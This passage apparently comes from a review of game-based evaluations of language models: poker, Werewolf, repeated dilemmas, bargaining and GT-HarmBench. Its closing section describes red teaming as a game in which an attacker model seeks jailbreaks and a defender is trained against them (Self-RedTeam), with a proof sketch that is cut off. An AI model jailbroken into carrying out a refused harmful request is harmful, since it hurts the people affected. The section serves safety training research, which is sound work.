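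The model plays hands in sessions of 100 and sees the full record of earlier hands in the session, including the cards an opponent folded, so it can learn how the opponent plays. It is prompted to maximise its expected winnings, to play near equilibrium by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent's habits. Without this instruction, a model might reasonably try to protect its chips or play an entertaining game. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model would aim for equilibrium play unprompted. If the model attempts two illegal actions in a row, the harness checks on its behalf if checking is legal and folds otherwise.

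GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record against every opponent. Grok 4 came third on winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, which lost heavily to most opponents. GPT-5 mini's losses make up about two-thirds of the six winning models' total winnings, so the results could be quite different without it.

In one test, *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) seated six language models at eight-player poker tables with a program that always folded and another that bet all its chips whenever it could. All six models made a profit, but the all-in program's losses equaled 99.3% of their combined gains.

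Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models and helps run the platform. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Flash led all the rankings, but in poker Pro came eighth and Flash sixth. Kelly's (2026) announcement, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, was published before the final poker results were out and claimed the top places only in chess and Werewolf.

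Newer models have since entered Game Arena poker. At the end of March, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Claude Opus 4.6 second, with 31.9 big blinds per 100 hands. Doroshenko later reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken first place on a separate benchmark, LLM Chess.

### Separating the roles in Werewolf

Werewolf has eight players. The two werewolves know each other, while the six villagers know only their own roles. One villager is the Seer, who learns another player's role each night, and another is the Doctor, who can protect someone from the werewolves' nightly attack. Each day, everyone debates and votes on whom to exile. The villagers win by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many werewolves as villagers.

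Under the usual rules of Werewolf, the villagers won 73% of test games. The Seer could announce its role at once, and the Doctor could then protect it every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the rules so that the Doctor couldn't protect itself or the same player twice in a row. They also stopped tied votes from eliminating anyone and rotated who spoke and voted first. These changes reduced the villagers' win rate to 57%. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, played all eight seats in these tests, so the balance may differ for other models.

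A model's overall win rate depends on its roles and team-mates as well as its skill. To separate the roles, the researchers calculated $v(m, r)$, the share of games that model $m$ won in role $r$, over 31,472 games. They then set up a game much like the one Liu and colleagues used for prompts. Two players each choose a model, $a$ and $b$, and a third chooses the role. The payoffs are

$$u_A = v(a, r) - v(b, r), \qquad u_B = -u_A, \qquad u_{\text{role}} = |u_A|.$$

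The third player therefore favours roles that separate the two models. A Nash equilibrium might put all the weight on a single role, which would make the ratings sensitive to chance results in that role. The researchers instead used a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by disobeying the mediator even after hearing the instruction. This is a stricter form of coarse correlated equilibrium. They chose the correlated equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly, and reduced the influence of noisy differences between win rates.

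A model's rating is its average result against the models and roles drawn from this equilibrium, and it can be split into a contribution from each role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, did badly as the Seer, which has to share what it knows without attracting suspicion. Because $v(m, r)$ averages over all opponents, the ratings can't show that one model fools a particular rival but not others.

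In a separate analysis of which models tended to beat which, the full data contained no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, so a cycle in a small set of results may be due to chance. Elo and two voting methods ranked the eight models in the same order as the equilibrium ratings. The equilibrium method is more elaborate, but it also showed where each model was weak and separated the top models more clearly.

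### Playing a near-equilibrium program

In Game Arena, a model's score depends on the other models in the pool. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having every model play the same strong program at two-player no-limit hold'em. GTO stands for "game theory optimal", the poker term for equilibrium play. The researchers' company makes the program and sells poker training based on it. In 2022, the program beat the poker program Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

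Each model played only 5,000 hands, but the benchmark adjusts the results for luck with a method called AIVAT. Suppose the model and the program each put 100 chips in the pot with cards still to come, and the model has an 80% chance of winning. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 chips. AIVAT subtracts 40 chips for good luck if the model wins and adds 160 for bad luck if it loses, so the model's adjusted score is 60 either way.

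AIVAT applies the same idea to each card and each of the program's random choices, using an estimate of what every situation is worth. As long as the probabilities are right, the corrections average to zero, so poor estimates leave more noise in the final score but don't bias it. AIVAT also averages over the hands the program could have held, given how it bet.

The adjustment can be large. GPT-5.4 finished ahead by 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over the program's possible hands reduced this to 5.52, and subtracting 9.59 for luck in the cards and 13.77 for luck in the program's choices left −17.84.

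Provost and colleagues say AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third, so evaluators need about a tenth as many hands. The full method requires knowing the exact probabilities with which one player chooses its actions, which is difficult when both players are language models.

| Player | Luck-adjusted big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 |
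| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 |
| Always fold | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Random actions | −284.9 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a player who folds every hand, while the best model lost a quarter as much as that player. The order of the top few models is uncertain because the standard error for GPT-5.3 is about 3, and Claude Opus 4.6's margin is 8.6 in one of the paper's tables and 4.4 in the other.

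In April and May 2026, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested two later models against the same program. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. Given the uncertainty, GPT-5.5 may be no better than GPT-5.3.

Short matches without luck adjustment can give implausible results. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, beat Slumbot by 2.8 big blinds per hand over 100 hands, while GPT-5 beat it by 0.1. Judging by the spread Provost and colleagues found for GPT-4, luck alone could easily shift the average of a player who bets wildly by that much over 100 hands.

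Some of the models' losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its hand wrong about 2% of the time, and GPT-4 once counted three fives among the shared cards as five. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some models' actions contradicted their reasoning. For example, one decided to fold a weak hand, then raised. All eight models in the paper lost to a near-equilibrium program at Leduc hold'em, though some lost by only 8 chips over 100 games, which could be luck.

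### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of poker mistake. A value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses money against a perfect opponent, such as folding the best possible hand. A frequency mistake is choosing an action that is part of equilibrium play, but too often or too rarely.

Their benchmark detects only value mistakes, meaning plays that lose on average against an equilibrium opponent. If an equilibrium player bluffs with a certain hand a third of the time, bluffing and checking with that hand must earn the same on average against an equilibrium opponent. A model that always or never bluffs with that hand loses nothing until its opponent adapts, and the program it faces here doesn't adapt. Likewise, the nit and the maniac in Kuhn poker lose nothing on average to an equilibrium player.

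The score is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability. GPT-5.3's result suggests that a worst-case opponent could win at least 16 big blinds per 100 hands from it, but the true figure could be much higher. The programs that Lisý and Bowling tested also had large weaknesses that their good match results did not reveal.

Provost and colleagues think the models are "likely highly exploitable" because their play is predictable. For example, when GPT-5.3 faces an opening raise, it re-raises with only the very best hands and calls with almost everything else, so opponents know to be careful when it re-raises. The researchers' inference is plausible, but they did not measure exploitability.

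Almost none of GPT-5.3's re-raises are made with weaker hands, which is stronger evidence that it is exploitable than always playing a given hand the same way would be. The opponent can't see the hand, so a player could bluff every time with some weak hands and never with others, and still bluff about as often overall as equilibrium play requires.

Measuring exploitability would be expensive because local best response requires knowing how the model would play each of more than a thousand possible hands in a given situation. Playing 5,000 ordinary hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915.

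### Can language models randomise?

To play a mixed strategy, a model has to work out the right probabilities and then randomize its moves accordingly. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found models that worked out the correct probabilities in a variant of matching pennies but failed to follow them when choosing moves.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested both steps using matching pennies with unequal prizes. Suppose the matcher wins 4 points if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing otherwise, while the other player wins 1 point whenever the coins differ. To keep the other player indifferent between heads and tails, the matcher should choose heads half the time, however large its own prize for heads. The other player should choose heads a fifth of the time, because the matcher then averages 4/5 of a point from either heads (4 × 1/5) or tails (1 × 4/5).

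The models chose almost the same action every time, and their choice depended on their own prize and the order of the options in the prompt. Even when told which probabilities to use, they usually picked the likelier action. More reasoning didn't fix this. When the models could see their past choices, they tended to alternate, fill quotas or repeat themselves.

Every model closely followed the probabilities it was given when it had an external tool for generating random choices. In the game itself, however, some models stopped using the tool as their own prize grew. People in earlier experiments also responded to the size of their own prize.

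Changing the prompt can also help. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) had a model write a random string and then use it to choose its moves in rock-paper-scissors. This made the moves random enough to hold off a strong opponent in 100-game matches.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested whether models recognise that they should randomise. Two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both secretly choose an unused horse, and the player with the faster horse wins a point. Choosing at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before every choice, the software privately suggested a random horse, so the model could randomise by accepting the suggestion.

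Yang measured how much better the choices fit a statistical model of a player who usually accepts the suggestions than one of a player who ignores them. With seven horses left, each accepted suggestion multiplies the evidence for randomising by about 4.6, and each rejected one by 0.4. The two weaker language models seldom randomised, whatever the prompt. The three stronger ones did so more often when the prompt told them that random choice was an equilibrium, but this may show only that they followed the prompt's hint. Against weaker opponents, they stopped randomising and sensibly exploited their opponents' habits instead. Each pair met only ten times per prompt, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

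### How the test set-up changes the ranking

Grok 4 came third in Game Arena poker, yet it lost to the GTO Wizard program at almost the same rate as a player who always folds. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which finished below it in Game Arena, lost only 22.3 and 30.1 big blinds per 100 hands to the same program. Grok 4's aggression may explain the difference. In Game Arena, it re-raised 57% of the time when the opponent opened with a raise, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this worked mainly against weaker players. The two benchmarks also used different prompts and stack sizes, and the models could see earlier hands only in Game Arena.

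In poker, better instructions can improve results more than a better model can. Li and colleagues built a harness that reads the cards correctly, adds advice from expert players and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions. It cut Claude Opus 4.6's losses from 20.4 to 8.0 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5.5's from 13.2 to 5.7. The expert rules without a language model lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 with a basic prompt.

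Li and colleagues also say their agents outperform Slumbot, because the agents lost less to the GTO Wizard program than Slumbot did. Losing less to GTO Wizard doesn't show that the agents would beat Slumbot or that they are harder to exploit.

The code that reads a model's answers can also distort the model's score. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, the software failed to read 125 of 232 answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking and checked or called for the model each time, so it made more than half of that player's decisions.

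Even when the games are the same, models' ranking depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Poker Arena* (2026), a Claude model won the most chips among seven models but ranked fifth on the average of nine skill scores, while a Grok model ranked first on that average and second on chips. Other benchmarks change the task. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs that then played each other, which is partly a test of programming. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best.

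Some results hold when the format changes. GPT-5.2 led Game Arena's two-player poker and came first among 17 models in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, which uses ten-player tables.

### Does game skill predict anything else?

Kelly writes that Werewolf tests the abilities AI agents need to work with people and other agents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues similarly say that games like poker use skills that apply directly to financial strategy and disaster response. Neither source compares the models' game results with their performance at such work.

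A model's rank in one game doesn't predict its rank in another very well. Among the eight models that played all three games, the rank correlation is about 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between Werewolf and poker, and 0.02 between chess and poker, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but these figures give little support to the idea that the games measure a single strategic ability.

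A correlation between game ratings and performance at work wouldn't settle the question either, because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. A more useful test would compare models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks and check whether, for example, the better negotiators are also better at Werewolf. A model that wins as a werewolf has shown that it can deceive others when the rules require it, but that is poor evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

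## Tests that mix conflict and cooperation

In a mixed-motive game, counting wins can put the players in the wrong order. Piche and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. If two players who reciprocate with tit-for-tat and one who always defects play each other in ten-round matches, the defector wins both of its matches by 14 points to 9, while the tit-for-tat players draw 30–30. The defector has the most wins but the fewest points, with 28 against 39 for each of the others.

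An Elo rating based on these wins and draws would also rank the defector first. A tit-for-tat player can never win a match, because it never defects more often than its partner. It does well by scoring many points in matches where its partner scores as many or slightly more.

### When cooperation is an equilibrium

Suppose both players know that round ten is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect there. Nothing in round nine can then change round ten, so both defect in round nine too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection in all ten rounds.

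If the end is uncertain, this argument has no last round to start from. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the match continues after each round, and suppose both players use "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the match. A player who keeps cooperating expects

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

while a player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

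$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when $\delta \ge 1/2$. When $\delta < 1/2$, no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round, because even permanent defection, the harshest punishment available, is not enough to deter a player from defecting.

Tit-for-tat punishes defection less, so sustaining cooperation requires a higher $\delta$. Its partner can alternate between defecting and cooperating to earn 5, 0, 5, 0, ..., which is worth $5/(1-\delta^2)$. This beats steady cooperation when $\delta$ is below 2/3.

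Mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how likely the match is to continue, since a player gains nothing by cooperating alone. An uncertain end makes cooperation possible between self-interested players but doesn't guarantee it.

### Measures that replace the win rate

The obvious alternative to counting wins is to measure how well the players do together. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, compare three measures of joint welfare. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs. Rawlsian welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls, is the lower of the two payoffs. Nash welfare takes each player's gain over the lowest payoff the game could give them and multiplies the two gains. For one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

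| Outcome | Utilitarian | Rawlsian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| One defects | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation ranks first on all three measures, but the ranking of the other outcomes depends on the measure. The sum of the players' payoffs is almost as high when one player exploits the other as when both cooperate, so an evaluator who uses the sum should also report each player's share.

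One test of fairness in dividing goods is envy-freeness, which requires that no player prefers another's share to their own. Suppose Ann values a painting at 8 and a clock at 6, and Ben values each at 5. Giving Ann both produces the highest total value, 14, but Ben envies her. Giving Ben the clock lowers the total to 13, but neither envies the other.

Evaluators also report the cooperation rate, the share of moves on which a player cooperates. It needs a companion measure, which is how much the player loses to a partner who defects. In ten rounds against someone who always defects, a player could guarantee 10 points by defecting too, so we can measure its loss as the shortfall from 10:

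| Tested strategy | Cooperation rate with a copy of itself | Points with a copy of itself | Points against a defector | Loss to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 30 | 9 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A test in which systems only play copies of themselves can't distinguish the first two strategies, even though a defector scores 50 points against one and 14 against the other.

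### Ten-round games with a known end

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, ran 1,224 games between language models. Each game had ten rounds and two players, with two options per player. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and the results so far. The researchers report scores for GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all from 2023 or earlier.

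The researchers scored a model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely for its benefit. GPT-4 did best overall, with 0.85. It scored 0.99 in games with an outcome that suited both players and 0.87 in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type. This measure rewards selfishness. In the researchers' main version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which awards 10, 8, 5 and 0 points instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, ten rounds of mutual cooperation would score only 0.80, while exploiting a partner in every round would score 1.

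One of GPT-4's partners in that game was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected for the rest of the match, so it earned 90 points and the program earned 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 72 and the program 82. Defecting therefore gained GPT-4 18 points but reduced the pair's total from 154 to 100.

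Akata and colleagues point out that defecting in every round is the equilibrium strategy when the number of rounds is known. But GPT-4 cooperated with a copy of itself in all ten rounds, including the last, and in further tests it didn't respond to changes in the probability of another round. Its defections therefore look more like a habit of retaliating than reasoning about the end of the game. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

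GPT-4 also lost points through stubbornness in another game, the Battle of the Sexes. A couple would rather go out together than apart, but one prefers football and the other ballet. In each round, a player gets 10 points if both go to that player's favourite, 7 if both go to the other's, and nothing if they go separately. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played a program that took turns, it chose its own favourite every time and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the program's pattern.

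GPT-4 could predict the program's next choice from the fifth round onwards, but it didn't act on the prediction. It began taking turns once the researchers prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. They then had 195 people play both games, some against GPT-4 with this prompt and some against GPT-4 without it. People who played the prompted version scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes, but about the same as the others in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

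### Tournaments with an uncertain end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs and ended each match at random. Their main tournaments had 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every player met every other, which took 276 matches, and the results determined how many copies of each strategy entered the next of five phases. A strategy with $N$ copies and an average score of $F$ per move received roughly

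$$N\left(\frac{F}{\bar F}\right)^2$$

copies, where $\bar F$ is the average over all strategies. Squaring makes small advantages count for more, so a strategy that scores 10% above average grows by 21%.

The prompt gave the models the probability that the match would end after each round and told them to maximise their total score. The more advanced pair of models did as follows, starting with two copies each:

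| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash: final copies | GPT-4o mini: cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini: final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 2 | 87.6% | 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 2 | 87.1% | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 16 | 95.7% | 0 |

When the chance that a match ends after each round is 10% or 25%, $\delta$ is 0.9 or 0.75, high enough to make even tit-for-tat an equilibrium. When the chance is 75%, $\delta$ is only 0.25. Two players who cooperate throughout each earn an average of 4 points per match, while a player who defects from the start against grim trigger earns an average of 5.33.

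Gemini adapted to the short matches, but GPT-4o mini did not. A test that measured only cooperation would have put GPT-4o mini far ahead in the same run in which it died out. GPT-4o mini retaliated in a few cases, but it seldom had the chance because three matches in four ended after the first round. It was instructed to maximise its own score, so we can't excuse its losses as deliberate generosity.

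The difference between the two models doesn't show in their average scores, which were 2.17 points per move for GPT-4o mini and 2.21 for Gemini. GPT-4o mini's average covers only the early phases, when some opponents still cooperated, while Gemini's also includes the later phases, when nearly all its opponents defected too.

In another tournament, GPT-4o mini had the same cooperation rate, 95.7%, but lost much less, going from four copies to three. The chance of ending was 10%, and its opponents were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a program that infers its opponent's strategy, and a program that moves at random. Claude 3 Haiku went back to cooperating 62.6% of the time after a partner exploited it and still grew from four copies to five, so forgiveness was not a serious handicap against these opponents.

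Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a change of one or two copies could easily be luck. The result at 75% is more convincing because the change was large and matches what theory predicts for a player who cooperates in very short matches.

### Safety risks written as games

Cobben and colleagues built GT-HarmBench to test how language models act when a game has serious consequences for other people. They started with the 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, and used GPT-5.1 to do most of the work:

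1. The model picked out 604 risks that involve strategic interaction and matched each with one or more of six simple games. This gave 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game.
2. It wrote a scenario for each pair, including a story from each player's point of view and payoffs between −10 and 10.
3. It scored the scenarios for realism and for how well they fitted the game, and 1,535 passed.

The largest groups were the Prisoner's Dilemma with 490 scenarios, Chicken with 379 and the stag hunt with 317. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. The other three games were the Battle of the Sexes, a pure coordination game and a game without conflict.

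The same model matched, wrote and filtered the scenarios, so it could have repeated its own errors at every step. The researchers made two independent checks. A program confirmed that the payoffs were in the right order for the intended game in 99.7% of scenarios. Two people also classified 30 scenarios from the text alone and agreed with each other on 26.

Each of 15 models then played one round against a copy of itself. The models achieved the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The results for six of them were:

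| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

More capable models did not consistently do better. GPT-4o, for example, scored higher than the much newer GPT-5.2. Wording also mattered. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time.

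In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Two copies of Claude would reach the best joint outcome. If Claude advised one country and Grok the other, Claude's country would get what the scenario describes as the minister's worst case. Playing models against each other instead of against copies of themselves lowered the average score by 6 points, and most of that drop was in the scores of the most cooperative models.

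The scoring also counts the rival's payoff as much as the minister's own. Equal weighting suits someone who wants to prevent arms races, but a minister might reasonably object to an adviser who used it. The benchmark measures how models affect joint outcomes, which is only part of what users want from them.

Cobben and colleagues tried to improve outcomes by adding a paragraph to the scenario describing an institution, such as a binding contract or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. Across six models, the mediator raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%, while contracts raised it by only 3. The mediator's gain may partly reflect how readily models follow recommendations, since the prompt only described the institutions and nothing enforced them.

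In Chicken, two of these additions increased crashes, from 6% of games to 26% when the players could exchange messages and to 38% when they had contracts. When the models learned that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight. Going straight is the best response to a driver who really will swerve, but both drivers crash if both reason this way.

### Bargaining

A negotiator can fail by missing a deal that would benefit both sides or by giving away too much to get one. The number of deals reached does not show whether the system gave away too much, and the system's own winnings do not show what the other side would have gained from a missed deal.

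In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) had language models divide a set of items that the two sides valued differently. They treated each model, together with its prompt, as one strategy in an empirical game. The game also included negotiators that were trained by reinforcement learning or followed simple rules, alongside nine language-model variants. They found the game's equilibria, measured regret, joint welfare and envy-freeness at those equilibria, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

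An example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose two negotiators are dividing 10 coins. Two flexible negotiators split them equally. A tough negotiator demands 8, which a flexible partner accepts, but two tough negotiators reach no deal and get nothing. If a fraction $p$ of negotiators are tough, a tough one earns $8(1-p)$ on average and a flexible one earns $2p + 5(1-p)$. These are equal at $p = 0.6$, when both earn 3.2 coins. Nobody can gain by switching, so regret is zero, yet the average pair earns only 6.4 of the 10 coins because 36% of negotiations fail.

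OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Conceding to such an opponent can be the right choice, since 2 coins are better than none, but it becomes a weakness when opponents can predict it, because they then gain by being tough. Smithline and colleagues also found that models made fewer blatant mistakes when the prompt gave more strategic guidance, so the results depend on the prompt as well as the model.

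Researchers can also choose games whose equilibria they can calculate. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* (2026), a workshop paper, used auctions, markets and public goods games. In a textbook auction, two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, both bid half their value in equilibrium. Against a rival who does this, a bidder who values the item at 80 and bids 40 wins 80% of the time and gains 40 each time, for an average of 32. If she bids 70, she always wins but gains only 10. The difference of 22 measures her mistake, and it doesn't depend on which other models took part.

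The workshop paper reports that language models conceded too much, gave way under strategic pressure and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. They were also prone to anchoring, where the opening number pulls the final agreement towards it. The paper compares the models with rational and adversarial opponents as well as with equilibrium predictions. Those opponents are especially useful in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. The usual equilibrium is to contribute nothing, so a model that contributes departs from equilibrium but may leave everyone better off. Researchers can detect exploitation from the model's losses to a player who contributes nothing, but not from its distance from equilibrium.

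Some inefficiency is also unavoidable when the parties have private information. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares language models with 216 people and with specially built programs in a game of trading coloured chips. It cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that, in general, no bargaining procedure can both secure every mutually beneficial trade and make it worthwhile for everyone to be honest about their values. For example, a seller may hold out for a higher price and occasionally lose a sale that both sides wanted. An evaluator who treats every lost trade as an error would hold models to a standard that perfectly rational players couldn't meet.

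Better negotiators may increase the total payoff without helping the weaker side. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, agreed treaties or set a shared budget. More capable models achieved higher joint efficiency, but they also took more from weaker partners. Suppose a stronger model raises the total from 100 to 120 and its own share from 50 to 80. The partner's share then falls from 50 to 40. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games.

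### Unfamiliar partners

Repeated play supports cooperation because players can punish a defection later, which they cannot do if they meet only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in every combination on four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. All six models always defected when they played only once.

The researchers then compared four ways of supporting cooperation. In one, the same players met repeatedly without knowing when the game would end. In another, each player met new partners every round and saw a record of their past behaviour. Cooperation that relied on repetition fell sharply when the partners varied.

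Using such a record is harder than replying to a familiar partner. A stranger who defected last time may have been greedy, or may have been punishing someone who was. To tell these cases apart, a player also needs to know what the stranger's earlier partners had done. Someone who cooperates with everybody makes the problem worse, because they leave the punishing to others.

Contracts and mediators worked best. The mediator here, unlike the one in GT-HarmBench, acts for the players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can see. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2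 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and nobody can exploit a player who delegates.

A contract can work similarly by changing the payoffs. If a lone defector must give the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, while cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. High scores under these rules show that a model understands the incentives, but they are weak evidence that it can judge whom to trust, because the rules remove most of the need for trust.

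### How far the score depends on the partners

The most basic objection to cooperation scores is that they depend partly on the partner. In Akata and colleagues' study, GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a copy of itself but in only one round out of ten with the program that defected once. An evaluator who tested GPT-4 with only one of these partners could have called it a perfect cooperator or a persistent defector, depending on the partner.

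The choice of partners can also change which strategy earns more. Go back to ten-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose a fraction $x$ of the partners always cooperate while the rest play tit-for-tat. A tested system that plays tit-for-tat earns 30 points with either kind. One that always defects earns 50 from unconditional cooperators and 14 from tit-for-tat players, for an average of

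$$50x + 14(1-x) = 14 + 36x.$$

Defection scores higher than tit-for-tat once $x$, the share of trusting partners, exceeds 4/9. Whether a test favours defection or reciprocity therefore depends on its mix of trusting and retaliating partners.

One response is to test the system against a varied pool of partners, including ones that retaliate, forgive, exploit or always cooperate, and to publish the result for each type. Users can then weight the results by the partners they expect. A single average over the pool would still depend on how many partners of each type the evaluators chose to include.

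A more ambitious approach is to let the results determine the mixture of models. Tewolde and colleagues report both average payoffs and the payoffs after a simulated process in which successful models become more common. They found that this process increased cooperation under their four arrangements. They also ranked the models by deviation ratings, under which extra copies of a trusting model can't inflate a defector's rank.

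Equilibrium analysis doesn't entirely remove the dependence on the starting pool. Consider a pool that contains only tit-for-tat players, in a fraction $y$, and players who always defect. Tit-for-tat earns more on average when

$$30y + 9(1-y) > 14y + 10(1-y),$$

which means when $y$ is above 1/17, or about 6%. Above that share tit-for-tat takes over, and below it defection does. Both are stable outcomes of the same table, and they differ by a factor of three in what each player earns.

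The outcome also depends on which strategies people thought to enter. In a cooperative pool, tit-for-tat with a defection added in round ten would spread because it scores slightly higher than ordinary tit-for-tat. Another player could then gain by defecting from round nine onward. Pools of ready-made strategies may contain neither, but an exploiter trained to maximise its own points might find both.

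## Red teaming as a game between attacker and defender

Red teaming is the search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. With a language model, the attacker usually looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to carry out a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. Human testers are expensive, so developers increasingly train a second language model to do the attacking. They then train the tested system, the defender, on whatever the attacker finds. If they repeat both steps long enough, the two models are much like two poker programs that learn by playing each other.

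### A theorem about safe equilibria

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, wrote this down as a zero-sum game and built a training method on it, called Self-RedTeam. The attacker picks a prompt $x$, the defender gives a reply $y$, and a reward model (a separate network that grades replies) gives the pair a score $r(x, y)$. An unsafe reply scores −1. A safe reply scores between 0 and 1, depending on its quality, and a bare refusal scores 0. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one:

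$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,],$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the two players' strategies and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any random choices they make.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some prompt gets an unsafe reply from the equilibrium defender. Then:

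1. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1. In equilibrium the attacker has no better prompt to switch to, so the score must already be −1.
2. The defender could refuse everything and score at least 0. It would therefore gain by switching, which can't happen in equilibrium.

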